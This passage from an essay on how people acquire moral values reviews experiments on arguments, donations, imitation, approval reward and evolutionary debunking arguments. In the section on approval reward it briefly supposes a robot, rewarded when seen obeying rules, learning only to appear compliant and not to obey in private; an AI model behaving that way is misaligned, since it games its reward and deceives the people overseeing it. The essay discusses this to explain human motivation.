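| The argument, then the emotional appeal | $47.40 |

The argument raised donations by about $6, and the researchers could not detect a difference between its effect and that of the emotional appeal. But the evidence for this increase is weak. The researchers tested only whether the argument increased donations (p = 0.036). Testing for a change in either direction would double the p-value to about 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold, although a second kind of test would still just meet it. The control group also read nothing, so the increase may have come from reading about poor children rather than from the argument itself.

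Lindauer and colleagues then asked people how they felt. Those who had read only the argument were about as upset as those who had read only the emotional appeal, and both groups were more upset than the control group. But the argument did not detectably change how strongly people agreed that they had a moral responsibility to help. The effect on feelings fits Haidt's idea that arguments work by stirring feelings, and it suggests that "rational" and "emotional" may be poor labels for the two appeals.

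Other experiments have found that stories work better than arguments. Schwitzgebel recalls in Nautilus' *This philosophical argument convinced people to give more to charity* that in his early experiments, moving stories about children rescued by charities increased donations, but philosophical arguments never did. One story was about Mamtha, a girl whose family a charity had saved from slavery in a sand mine, and adding an argument to it made no difference to donations.

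*Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022) reports four experiments in which people could donate part of $10. The money was hypothetical in the first experiment and came from possible winnings in the rest. All the stories and some of the arguments raised donations, by about $1 on average. How much people gave seemed to depend on how absorbed they were in the text.

Schwitzgebel wondered whether he had written bad arguments. He and Cushman invited people to submit better ones, which had to be fairly dry. They planned to test the 20 most promising against a passage from a school physics textbook. Singer and Lindauer wrote the winning argument, about an eye infection that slowly blinds children in poor countries. A cheap treatment can prevent the blindness. They argued that most parents would pay a thousand times as much to save their own child's sight if they could afford it, and that another child's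 suffering surely matters at least a thousandth as much. The Experimental Philosophy Blog later announced a preprint by Schwitzgebel, Cushman and others on which elements make such arguments effective.

Stories also did best in the newest comparison, *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025), which asked people in three experiments how much they would give directly to poor families. In the first, a recipient's own account of her life raised donations the most, but a Singer-style argument and a set of facts about the programme's results each raised them too. In the third, however, people gave about the same amount whether the figures they read made the programme look highly effective or barely useful.

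So people may give more after reading a reason even if its content didn't influence them. To show that an argument persuades by its logic, a study should also test a bad version with the same subject and tone but a conclusion that doesn't follow.

### Keeping a verdict and giving up a principle

Reasons have much less effect once people have made up their minds. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. They then showed each person reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both, and asked them to choose again. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their choice a little more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but most people in every group kept their original choice.

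Participants also rated reasons on their own side as better. Stanley and colleagues took this as a sign of bias, as Haidt would. But participants may have chosen their side because they found the reasons for it better, which would produce the same ratings. Many moral dilemmas also have good reasons on both sides, and someone who has already thought of the opposing reasons learns nothing from reading them. By contrast, many of the students in the meat studies had probably never thought through a reply to Rachels.

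Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel found in 2015 that a single counterexample could change a more general belief. Their participants strongly agreed with a principle of saving the most lives, then considered a dilemma, like that of the surgeon and his five patients, in which most people reject applying it. Afterwards they agreed with the principle less, and the change lasted at least several hours.

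This is the kind of adjustment that reflective equilibrium calls for, and people made it without any training in philosophy. But they gave up some of the principle and kept the intuition, so Haidt could accept the result too. The opposite result would have been harder to reconcile with his model. It may be easier to change someone's mind about a principle, which she might never have used, than about a case that makes her recoil.

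### People who reason about ethics for a living

Haidt thinks philosophers reason in private more than most people, so if private reasoning improves behaviour, professors of ethics should be among the first to benefit. Over several years of research, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on measures such as giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and returning library books.

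Eating meat is the clearest example of how people's behaviour can differ from their moral opinions. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* reports that almost 60% of ethicists said it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and about 20% of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in how much meat they said they ate.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment, because nobody assigned these people to study ethics. People who worry about their own conduct may be more likely to choose the subject, and they might have behaved worse without it. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that ethics may have had its full effect on the professors while they were still students. More than half of the teaching assistants in the first meat study were vegetarians, which suggests that younger philosophers do act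 on their arguments, but vegetarians may also be more likely to study philosophy.

Schwitzgebel suggests instead that people mostly aim to behave about as well as those around them. If so, an ethicist will eat what her colleagues eat, however much her opinions change. But a student who spends an hour hearing her classmates take vegetarianism seriously may revise her idea of what is normal and eat less meat as a result.

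### Do the reasons produce the disgust?

In 1997 Paul Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess described a process they called moralization, in which something morally neutral comes to seem right or wrong. They compared people who avoided meat for moral reasons with people who avoided it for their health. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided a wider range of animal foods.

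A comparison made at a single time can't show whether moral vegetarians' convictions caused their disgust at meat. They may have first become convinced that eating meat was wrong, which made meat disgusting to them. Or they may have already found meat disgusting and later looked for respectable reasons, as Haidt's model might suggest. They may also have seen more footage of slaughterhouses, which could have caused both the disgust and the conviction.

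In 2003, Daniel Fessler and colleagues tested whether disgust at meat usually comes before the moral belief that eating it is wrong. If it did, people who are easily disgusted in general should be more likely to become moral vegetarians. Their survey did not show this pattern, and they concluded that the moral beliefs had probably produced the disgust. This fits the idea that a means can become an end. Someone who at first refuses bacon only to spare pigs may come to find the refusal worthwhile in itself, because the smell of bacon now repels her.

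Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, have found a larger role for feelings. In 2019 Matthew Feinberg and colleagues reported three such studies. One followed students through a university course that dealt with the suffering of farmed animals. In the other two, people took a short course built around upsetting videos. People were more likely to come to see eating meat as a moral issue if thinking about it made them feel emotions such as disgust and guilt, or if they connected it with a moral principle they already held, which the researchers called moral piggybacking.

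Reasons and feelings often seem to strengthen each other. For example, a student who already thinks that cruelty is wrong learns how farmers keep hens, connects the two and feels disgusted. Her disgust makes the question seem more important the next time she thinks about it. But people whose feelings changed may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure, and the videos combined reasons with horrible images. A better test would give one group only the argument and another only the images, then measure disgust and conviction every few days to see which changed first.

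### Judgments, purchases and ends

These studies measured different things, and none of them directly measured whether someone had acquired a new end.

| Research | Judgment | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Meat-ethics classes | Whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Food purchases and pledges |
| Donation experiments | In some, attitudes to giving | Money promised, mostly from possible winnings |
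| Reasons for and against a verdict | Choices in imaginary dilemmas | None |
| Counterexample experiment | Agreement with a principle | None |
| Ethics professors | Opinions about eating meat and other conduct | What they reported and, for some conduct, what researchers observed |
| Moral and health vegetarians | Reasons for avoiding meat, and disgust at it | Which foods they said they avoided |

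A change in what people say about right and wrong is a poor guide to what they will do. In the first meat study, students' judgments about whether eating factory-farmed meat was unethical were only weakly related to how often they bought meat afterwards, explaining less than 2% of the variation (r = −0.13). In the follow-up, students who had said they would eat little or no factory-farmed meat for the next month still bought meat in 17% of their purchases, compared with 26% for the others.

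A change in what students buy is weak evidence of a change in what they value for its own sake. A student who skips the burger may have cared about animals all along, or she may just want to fit in with classmates who took the pledge. As with the children who copied a generous adult, we would have better evidence that she had come to value animal welfare for its own sake if she also made choices the class never mentioned, such as paying more for eggs from hens that can go outside.

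## Are imitation, culture and reasoning forms of reinforcement?

A student who stops buying burgers after a class on the ethics of meat may have accepted the argument, copied her classmates or picked up a new idea of what is normal. A defender of reinforcement can agree and still argue that reward was the underlying cause. Perhaps her friends smiled when she pledged to stop, or she felt pleased with herself. The defender can add that she would be unlikely to listen to teachers or copy friends if doing so had never been rewarded.

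The defender has made more than one claim here, and readers can easily treat good evidence for the most modest one as if it also supported the boldest.

### What "only reinforcement" can mean

The boldest claim, the strict reinforcement-only account, is that a person holds each of her values because that particular value has brought her rewards. It implies that the student must have received rewards for sparing animals, or for something very similar, before she could value their welfare for its own sake.

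A more modest claim is that reward supplies only the motive for a moral value, and people learn its content through other processes. The student learned from an article what happens on factory farms and why it might be wrong. On this view, reward explains only why she cares, perhaps because she has always found suffering unpleasant to think about or wants her friends to admire her.

The most modest claim is that children become good at imitating and reasoning partly because both bring rewards. Cigales came to a similar conclusion about why children copy people who get rewards.

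The claim about abilities is probably true, but it doesn't show that each value brought rewards. Suppose a girl's parents reward her for learning to read, and at fifteen she reads a book that turns her into a pacifist. The rewards explain why she can read but not why she is a pacifist, because she could have used the same skill to read a book in praise of war. Similarly, Thomas Clarkson wrote about slavery to win a prize, but the prize doesn't explain why he gave up his career to fight the slave trade.

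The same applies to evolution. Colombo (2013), in *Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance*, points out that natural selection may act much more on how people learn and decide than on what they learn. If so, people can learn and follow norms that are irrational or even immoral. A way of learning can be useful overall even if some of the norms people learn through it have never benefited anyone.

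### A reward for being liked

A theory from 2025 traces much of moral motivation to what its author calls approval reward, an innate reward for other people's approval. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, an earlier essay by the same author, describes other innate drives as rewards built into the brain, such as those that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry.

Suppose a girl shows a drawing to her older cousin. If the cousin looks at her and seems pleased, the girl feels good, and if the cousin seems annoyed, she feels bad. The feeling is strongest when she likes the other person and thinks they are important. This is supposed to explain why 13-year-olds pick up norms from 17-year-olds but ignore the norms of 40-year-olds or make a show of breaking them.

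Even when her cousin isn't in the room, the girl gets a fainter version of the same reward by imagining what her cousin would think. Because this is so easy, the author suspects that people do it thousands of times a day, usually without noticing. On this account, pride comes from this imagined approval. A boy whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when he puts on a pair, even if he is alone.

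The theory explains acting on principle in the same way. Suppose a woman finds a wallet on an empty road. When she thinks of keeping it, she sees herself as someone she admires would see her, and the thought feels bad. It may still feel bad when she is certain nobody will find out, just as someone sitting on a box with a giant spider sealed inside may feel nervous even though the spider can't escape. But the author thinks this feeling may be weak, and expects people to break norms more often when they are confident they won't be caught.

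An ordinary reward for good behaviour might not encourage it in private. If an engineer pressed a reward button whenever she saw a robot following the rules, the author would expect the robot to learn to be seen following them, and it would have no reason to follow them in secret. People are different, on this theory, because their innate reward responds to thoughts as well as events, so a woman's thoughts can still affect her reward when she is alone with a wallet.

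Adam Smith put forward a similar idea in 1759. He thought that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that they judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them. In the newer theory, the imagined audience is a person's friends and idols rather than an impartial spectator, so if they admire ruthlessness, she will take pride in being ruthless.

So approval reward mainly supports the claim that reward supplies the motive. The learner in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation had to build its internal reward from its caregiver's past rewards, whereas according to the approval reward theory, people are born with the reward and learn from others what to be proud of. Approval reward could also explain why people endorse values they don't act on. Someone may enjoy thinking of herself as a person who studies Swahili, because her friends would be impressed, but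 not enjoy studying it. An ethicist who condemns eating meat but still eats it may be in the same position.

The theory is speculative. Its author thinks that small groups of cells deep in the brain produce the reward, but nobody has identified them.

### Why punish someone else?

Approval reward gives people a motive to follow norms, but it doesn't by itself explain why they punish others for breaking them. Suppose everyone in a village admires honesty. A woman can win approval by being honest, but she can win it by punishing a liar only if her neighbours take the punishment as a sign that she values honesty. If nobody had ever punished a liar, her neighbours would not have learned to see it that way, and she would have no reason to start. A reader who raised this objection added that people punish even harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes, which sympathy for a victim can't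 explain.

The author replied that people must first have become angry for reasons unrelated to norms. For example, two sisters want different things for dinner, and each gets annoyed with the other for preventing her from getting what she wants. People learn from many such quarrels that someone who is angry at an act probably thinks it bad. A woman can then show an honest friend how much she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. The author admitted that the first step, from a thwarted wish to anger, still needed explaining.

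Heyes reviews some evidence that helps to fill this gap. Rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight another animal, so aggression can be rewarding without anyone's approval. She also reports that in everyday settings in Western countries, people seldom accept a loss to punish someone for wronging a third person when nobody is watching. They do it more often in laboratory games, where the experimenter is always watching. This is roughly what we would expect if people punish on behalf of strangers mostly to impress someone.

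### Learning to want approval

People may learn to want approval rather than being born wanting it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that this could happen through conditioned reinforcement. When a baby's parents are happy, she tends to get food, warmth and gentle handling. When they are upset, she may hear shouting. After enough of these pairings, her parents' approval becomes valuable to her in itself. If this is right, children whose parents' moods did little to predict what would happen next should grow up caring less about approval, whereas an innate reward would not depend on such experience.

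The paper also explains why approval would be useful to learn from. A mother's scolding upsets a child who picks a poisonous mushroom, but the child might die if she had to learn by eating one. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, soil, weather or his technique was to blame, but an experienced neighbour can frown at his technique while he is still sowing.

Approval can even maintain a practice whose users misunderstand why it works. Kantu farmers in Borneo choose where to plant by watching birds. Joseph Henrich has suggested that this helps them because it makes their choice close to random. Left to their own judgement, farmers tend to plant where there has just been a flood, because they mistakenly believe another is unlikely. The Kantu could hardly have worked out the benefit of choosing at random from their harvests, which vary for many reasons. But if neighbours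 approve of people who consult the birds and disapprove of those who try something else, the practice can last.

This explains well how approval spreads behaviour. It explains moral values less completely, because the paper counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm and leaves open how people internalize norms. A Kantu farmer, for example, may consult the birds only to keep his neighbours happy.

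Brain scans support the idea that agreement is rewarding. In studies that Heyes cites, adults rated faces or music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. In a more recent study, people learned which of two options a group preferred and which of two boxes earned them points. Both kinds of learning relied on the same processes involving dopamine.

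Heyes anticipates the objection that these studies are about what is common, not what is right. Disliking a popular song, for example, wrongs nobody. She replies that people don't clearly separate the common from the right, as when children think a Hibble ought to behave like other Hibbles. But even if agreement about right and wrong is rewarding in the same way, that doesn't show where a person's opinions came from, because people also enjoy hearing that others share a view they reached by themselves.

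### Learning how to decide

There is better experimental evidence that reward affects how people reason. In experiments by Maier and colleagues, participants learned from the outcomes of 13 dilemmas whether to trust moral rules or weighing costs and benefits. The researchers call this metacognitive moral learning because people learn about ways of deciding, not only about particular acts.

Suppose a woman is in the group for whom weighing costs and benefits always leads to good outcomes. In one dilemma she breaks a rule by pushing a man to save others, and the outcome is good. In the next she follows a rule by quitting her job at a laboratory that tests on animals, and the outcome is bad. What she learns depends on what she thinks caused these outcomes.

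In one of the models that Maier and colleagues compared, people keep a running estimate of the chance of a good outcome. If she starts out neutral, the estimate is:

estimated chance = (good outcomes + 1) / (all outcomes + 2)

If she attributes the outcomes to her way of deciding, her estimate for weighing costs and benefits rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and her estimate for following rules falls to 1/3. But she might attribute them to acting instead of doing nothing. Acting has now succeeded once and failed once, so her estimate for it is still 1/2, and she has no reason to decide differently next time.

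People should carry the lesson over to quite different choices only if they learn about ways of deciding. Maier and colleagues tested this by asking participants afterwards how far they accepted harming some people for the greater good and how strongly they believed in moral rules. Some participants also divided £200 between two medical charities. One promoted trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to develop vaccines faster, and the other supported conventional research.

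The table compares the group for whom weighing costs and benefits had turned out well with the group for whom following rules had turned out well. The differences in attitude are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread between people.

| Experiment | Participants | Accepting harm for the greater good | Belief in moral rules | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 0.56 higher | Not measured | Not measured |
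| 2 | 380 | 0.42 higher | 0.17 lower | £97.70 to the infection trials, against £86.73 |
| 3 | 834 | 0.52 higher | 0.20 lower | No detectable difference overall |
| 4 | 727 | Higher among metacognitive learners | Lower among metacognitive learners | Different among metacognitive learners |

In the fourth experiment, participants answered these questions about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the first researchers wanted.

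The effect on donations is less certain than the effect on attitudes. In the second experiment, it was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.047). In the third, it appeared only among people whose choices suggested that they had learned about ways of deciding, and in the fourth, the researchers looked only at such people. These learners made up 86% to 93% of participants when weighing costs and benefits led to good outcomes, but only 28% to 42% when following rules did. The researchers identified learners by their behavior after they were assigned to a group, so the learners in the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

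Maier and colleagues suggest one reason for the imbalance is that weighing costs and benefits is a single method, while the dilemmas involved many different rules. For example, learning that telling the truth works out well doesn't teach someone whether to quit her job.

The experiments also suggest that participants learned about means rather than ends. They came to expect better outcomes from the method that had worked. But the two groups felt about equally bad when they imagined doing something harmless that looks harmful, such as firing a prop gun, so learning had not detectably changed how they felt about the acts themselves.

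Still, people can come to value for its own sake something they first used as a means. Maier and colleagues note that some people who insist on following rules whatever the consequences may have learned to do so from consequences. Such learning would take longer than a short experiment, and for now their results mainly support the modest claim about abilities.

### How much can a nod teach?

A reward carries very little information about why something was good. Suppose a religion sorts 30 foods into permitted and forbidden ones. There are 2³⁰ ways to do this, or about 1.07 billion. If a child thinks all of them equally likely and learns only from her mother's nod or frown at each food, she needs to see her mother's reaction to all 30 foods to learn the whole code, though her mother could read her the list in a minute.

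Real codes have patterns, so a clever child would need fewer nods and frowns. She might notice that her mother frowns at several kinds of shellfish and guess that the others are forbidden too. But then she has learned part of the code by looking for patterns, and the frowns only helped her check her guesses. A doctrine is also harder to teach this way than a list of foods. Nods would probably not teach her that a just war must be a last resort unless she already had most of the ideas in that doctrine.

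People and animals can also learn without any reward an observer can see. In the experiments by Sharpe and her colleagues, rats learned which sound followed another but did not come to value the first sound. This suggests that facts are easier to learn without reward than values are. The children who came to want plastic discs without ever receiving one are a possible exception.

A history of reward also isn't enough to explain which habits become moral values. Using a bookmark is rewarded again and again, but nobody thinks it wrong to lose one's place in a book. For years children obey the rule against driving, yet most start driving without feeling guilty as soon as they are old enough.

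One answer is that people moralize whatever others teach them to see in moral terms. Another is that moralizing is useful when people need to trust each other. A shopkeeper is more likely to trust an assistant who thinks stealing is wrong than one who thinks it isn't worth the risk. Both answers are plausible, but they explain the difference by what people teach and whom they need to trust, not by how much reward the habit brought.

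### An argument about integrity

The person who proposed the approval-reward theory had earlier argued about this with the person who proposed in 2023 that people learn values mainly through language. According to that 2023 proposal, learned concepts such as justice guide people most when their basic needs are met.

The first author objected that a person who is warm and well fed still has a strong innate drive for social status, and that impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating. The author also doubted that words matter much, because many words have two meanings and people have no trouble valuing what one meaning refers to and not the other. Some people also struggle to put their values into words at all.

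The proponent of the language proposal replied that "linguistic" was meant to cover abstract concepts in general, which language shapes and helps people share. They agreed that status is rewarding, but not that it directly explains nearly everything people do. People often pursue status through complicated values they have learned.

The first author accepted this and gave integrity as an example. Social drives and particular experiences had probably led to the belief that acting with integrity is good. But integrity was now more than a means to an end. It provided some motivation, though not always enough, even when there was no chance of getting caught.

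By this point they disagreed mainly about how strongly innate social drives steer people towards some concepts rather than others. Both could accept that reward supplies the motive and that learned concepts supply much of the content. They did not settle whether a value such as integrity eventually becomes independent of imagined approval. If it still depends on approval, a person who loses respect for the people who value integrity should begin to lose her own.

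### Keeping other people predictable

*The sense of should* (Theriault, Young and Barrett, 2021) proposes that people conform to others' expectations to keep their social world predictable, not simply for approval. Processing new information takes energy, and people who behave unexpectedly cause others to behave unexpectedly too. In this account, the feeling of obligation comes from anticipating this uncertainty.

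Suppose a man in a crowded lift thinks of facing the other passengers instead of the doors. He may feel that he shouldn't. On this account, he feels this because he can't predict what the others would do next. If he faces the doors, they will behave as people in lifts usually do, and he can think about something else.

Theriault and colleagues accept that people sometimes conform to win approval, but think that at other times people simply feel obliged, whatever the effect on their reputation. These motives are hard to tell apart because approval and predictability usually go together. They would conflict if a man known for being stingy considered buying lunch for the whole office, since his colleagues would be both delighted and astonished. The idea should appeal to him if he mainly wants approval, but make him uneasy if he mainly wants to be predictable.

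Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, describe the motive as fragile. One problem is that it depends on what other people expect, and they may expect bad behaviour. A nurse whose colleagues all expect her to keep quiet about falsified records would feel that she ought to keep quiet. In *Our brains use morality to save energy*, Theriault-Brown extends the idea to moral feelings, which he thinks make people's behaviour predictable to themselves as well as to others, and argues that it can explain extreme self-sacrifice. The nurse might then speak up because silence would make her behaviour unpredictable to herself. That is possible, but the theory could equally explain her silence, which would make her predictable to her colleagues.

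A defender of reinforcement could also absorb the theory by calling the relief of certainty a reward.

### When everything counts as a reward

One can always defend the claim that reward explains all values by defining a reward as whatever strengthens a thought or an action. Anything that strengthens a value is then a reward. This makes the claim true by definition but useless, because no discovery about how people learn could count against it.

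Approval reward faces a version of this problem. Its author uses it to argue that people save up for a car because saving already makes them proud. One reader replied that a theory that can explain this could explain almost anything, and asked what it predicts that other theories don't.

The same difficulty can be harder to see in a mathematical model. The model that best fitted the choices in Najar and colleagues' experiments treats seeing another person's choice as if it were a reward. But the watcher had done nothing to bring about that choice. The model's fit shows that her preference shifted as it would have after a reward, but it doesn't show that she received one.

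A researcher can test a claim about reward only by specifying in advance what the reward is and when it occurs. "She is honest because honesty is rewarded" is too vague to predict anything. If the proposed reward is her father's imagined approval, the researcher can predict that she will be less honest if she stops caring what he thinks, unless someone else's approval takes its place.

### Four tests

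The table applies four such tests to a woman who values honesty or might come to value it. The last column is for the view that people can acquire some ends by copying or reasoning, without any reward. The table omits the claim that reward shaped her ability to imitate and reason, because that claim is compatible with every result.

| Test | If each value must have brought rewards | If reward supplies only the motive | If some ends need no reward |
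|---|---|---|---|
| **Devaluation:** the approval that first made her honest stops mattering to her | She stays honest only if honesty has already become an end through conditioned reinforcement | She stays honest while something else she cares about supports it | She can stay honest without any such support |
| **Absence of reward:** she sees a man act honestly, and neither of them gains by it | She does not come to value honesty | She may come to value it if she admires him, or already cares about something that honesty serves | She may come to value it just because she sees that he does |
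| **One argument:** a friend gives her a new reason to be honest | Her values change little until honesty starts to pay off | Her values can change at once, if the reason appeals to something she cares about | Her values can change at once, even if it doesn't |
| **New cases:** she faces a kind of lie she has never met before | She objects if it resembles lies that turned out badly for her | She objects if it fits her idea of dishonesty | She objects if it fits her idea of dishonesty |

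The test with new cases can't distinguish between the last two views, because both allow her to learn what honesty is without reward. The other tests can, but only if the researcher measures what she cares about beforehand. Otherwise, if she changes her mind after one conversation, a defender of the reward view can always say that the argument must have appealed to something she already cared about.

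## Does a value's origin affect whether it is justified?

Suppose a researcher ran these tests and found that the woman is honest because her parents praised her for it as a child. This would explain why she values honesty, but it wouldn't show whether she is right to. To justify the value, she would need reasons, for example that people can't run their own lives well if others lie to them.

Someone who rejects a belief just because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists later found plenty of good evidence for the ring.

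Some causes of a belief are also reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen.

### When an origin weakens a reason

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), a paper on which values AI systems should follow, adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. You no longer have a reason to hold the belief until you look it up, but the discovery isn't evidence that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater.

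A debunking argument about values has two premises. The causal premise is that a certain process produced someone's conviction. The epistemic premise is that this process would have produced the conviction whether or not it was true. If both premises are right, the person's certainty is no evidence that the conviction is true.

Suppose a man feels strongly that eating meat is wrong but, setting that feeling aside, thinks it is as likely to be wrong as not. If 80% of people with his upbringing would have this feeling whether or not eating meat is wrong, the feeling isn't evidence either way, and the chance that eating meat is wrong stays at 50%. If 80% would have the feeling if eating meat were wrong but only 40% if it weren't, the feeling doubles the odds, and the chance rises to 67%.

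It is harder to say what "if it weren't wrong" means for an act such as torturing children for fun, since many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different. A debunker can instead ask whether the process that produced the belief could easily have led to a different one. A pupil who drew 56 out of a hat as the answer to 7 × 8 has no reason to trust it, even though the correct answer could not have been anything else, because the pupil could easily have drawn another number.

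### Do the four routes lead towards the truth?

Parents praise what they think is right. If the woman's parents had admired cunning, they might have praised her for clever lies, so their praise is only as reliable as their opinions. But some rewards and punishments don't depend on anyone's opinions. When a toddler hits her brother, he cries whether or not their parents disapprove of hitting.

Railton argues that learning from such experiences can make people's judgments sensitive to real harms and benefits, partly independently of what their community thinks. To avoid assuming that one moral theory is correct, he relies on features that most theories expect of moral thinking: it is impartial, general and consistent, guides action, takes account of who benefits or suffers, and doesn't depend on anyone's special authority. Few people seriously doubt that harm matters, so this is a reasonable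 place to start, although a debunker could still ask how we know that it does.

A bigger problem is that experience can train people's sympathies badly. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, cites a 1982 experiment in which people played a game where they grimaced while seeing someone smile, or smiled while seeing someone grimace. After only 16 of these occasions, they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile and smile at a grimace. A child who regularly gained from her brother's losses might learn to enjoy his distress.

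Whether a value learned by imitation is justified depends largely on whom the person copies. Heyes distinguishes learning about other people from learning from them, in which what the learner picks up depends on what the other person knows. Children in West Africa learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They couldn't safely discover the method for themselves, and they can rely on it without understanding it. Similarly, a girl who copies her father's honesty may benefit from good reasons that he never told her, but copying him gives her no good reasons if he had none.

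People who prepared manioc badly would soon find out, because they would fall ill. Moral traditions seldom face such a clear test. Heyes thinks cultural selection could make morality serve its function well, but that function might be to keep the peace, which an unjust system such as caste can do for centuries.

Conformity can also make agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is. In the two villages that ended up with opposite views on charging interest, each majority grew only because people copied it. A villager who learned this should give much less weight to the fact that most of her neighbours agree with her.

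Reasoning seems the most likely of the four to produce justified values, because a person who reasons well accepts a conclusion only if her premises support it. But many of her premises come from her upbringing or from evolved feelings.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known debunking argument is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, regardless of what anyone thinks or would think after careful reflection.

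Street argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, and that they should repay those who help them. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

On her account, people genetically inherited tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response. These tendencies were simpler than finished moral judgments, but they influenced what people came to believe. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by other males, human morality would probably look very different.

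A realist then has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truth. If they are unrelated, relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. Reaching Bermuda would take an extraordinary coincidence, and in the same way, most of our values would probably be wrong.

Alternatively, the realist can say that evolution favoured people who recognised moral truths, as it favoured animals that could see predators. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and prefers a rival. On the rival account, people who felt they should repay help did better because they repaid it and kept their allies, whether or not it was true that they should. The feeling works much like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. She considers this account simpler, clearer and better at explaining why people make these particular judgments.

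Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the realist's hypothesis against the three main objections to it. Other realists think they don't need the hypothesis. In 2010 David Enoch proposed that survival is generally good and that evolution made people value things that help them survive. Their values would then tend to be right, and not by luck, even though people did not come to hold them because they were true. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that a form of realism defended by T. M. Scanlon also avoids Street's dilemma without a tracking relation, but faces another version of the dilemma.

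Enoch's reply assumes that survival is good, which is the kind of judgment Street questions. A realist can answer that we also have to use our eyes to show that they are reliable. This comparison helps only if we already have good reason to trust our moral judgments as we trust our eyes. Street thinks science gives us a reason not to, because it can explain our moral judgments without appealing to moral truths, whereas the best explanation of why people see trees includes trees.

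*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that Street's argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. If evolution also influenced what we count as good evidence, what we ought to believe would depend on our attitudes too, which many philosophers find absurd. Street thinks her argument can indeed be extended to reasons for belief.

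The premise that evolution explains our moral beliefs is also open to doubt. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, points out that natural selection for a behaviour doesn't by itself explain a norm that demands it. For example, people may have evolved to feel no sexual desire for those they grew up with, but the incest taboo is about siblings rather than everyone one grew up with, and it applies to other people's behaviour as well as one's own.

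### "You believe that only because of where you grew up"

Street says her dilemma applies to any cause of people's values if the cause has enough influence and the best explanation of that influence doesn't involve moral truth. Culture might meet both conditions.

Most Americans who now approve of marriage between black and white people would probably have disapproved if they had been adults in 1958. White argues that such facts often give people no reason to doubt their views beyond the disagreement itself. Someone who approves already knows that most people in 1958 did not. If those people were as well informed and thoughtful as she is, their disagreement is a reason for doubt, wherever she grew up. If they ignored good evidence, the fact that she might have ignored it too doesn't make their view more credible. Similarly, she would have believed that the sun goes round the earth if she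 had been born in 1200, but that gives her no reason to doubt modern astronomy.

How much disagreement should worry her is a separate dispute. *Disagreement* (2012) examines the argument that it is irrational to keep a belief when someone you accept as your equal on the question disagrees. But the argument applies only if the other person really does have similar evidence and a similar ability to judge it, and such people may be hard to find.

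Tersman (2015), in *Debunking and Disagreement*, asks whether these two challenges affect each other. They seem to, because knowing how people formed their opinions helps us decide how much their disagreement should count. For example, a hundred villagers who copied one another provide less evidence than ten who each thought the question through.

A belief's origin can also matter when nobody disagrees. If everyone had taken the baobab pill, everyone would agree about baobabs, but anyone who learned about the pill would still have to look up the answer. White's reply therefore works better against the objection that people's values depend on where they grew up than against Street's, which concerns influences on the whole species.

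### What realists and constructivists say about inherited values

For a realist, at least one of the two villages is wrong about charging interest, unless their circumstances differ in some way that matters. The villagers adopted their view by copying the majority, which had nothing to do with whether the view was true. They therefore need another reason to hold it, such as evidence about what debt does to poor families.

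Street recommends constructivism instead. In the version she describes, what a person has reason to do depends on which judgments they would accept in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting all their values to fit one another. On this view, an origin in evolution or village life doesn't count against a person's values, because moral truth is constructed from those values.

A constructivist can still say people make mistakes. Street's example is a man who thinks someone's membership of another group is a reason to treat that person worse. He is wrong if he would give up this judgment in reflective equilibrium. A villager who approves of interest is wrong in the same way if her concern for the poor would lead her to reject interest once she knew the facts. But if the two villages would still disagree after this reflection, both could be right.

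One objection to constructivism is that it implies a slave owner who made all his judgments coherent, and still approved of slavery, would have made no mistake, because there are no standards other than his own. A constructivist might reply that no real slave owner could reach that state if he knew the facts and cared about anyone's suffering, but this is a hopeful guess about psychology. A realist can say that the slave owner was wrong, but then has to explain how anyone could know that.

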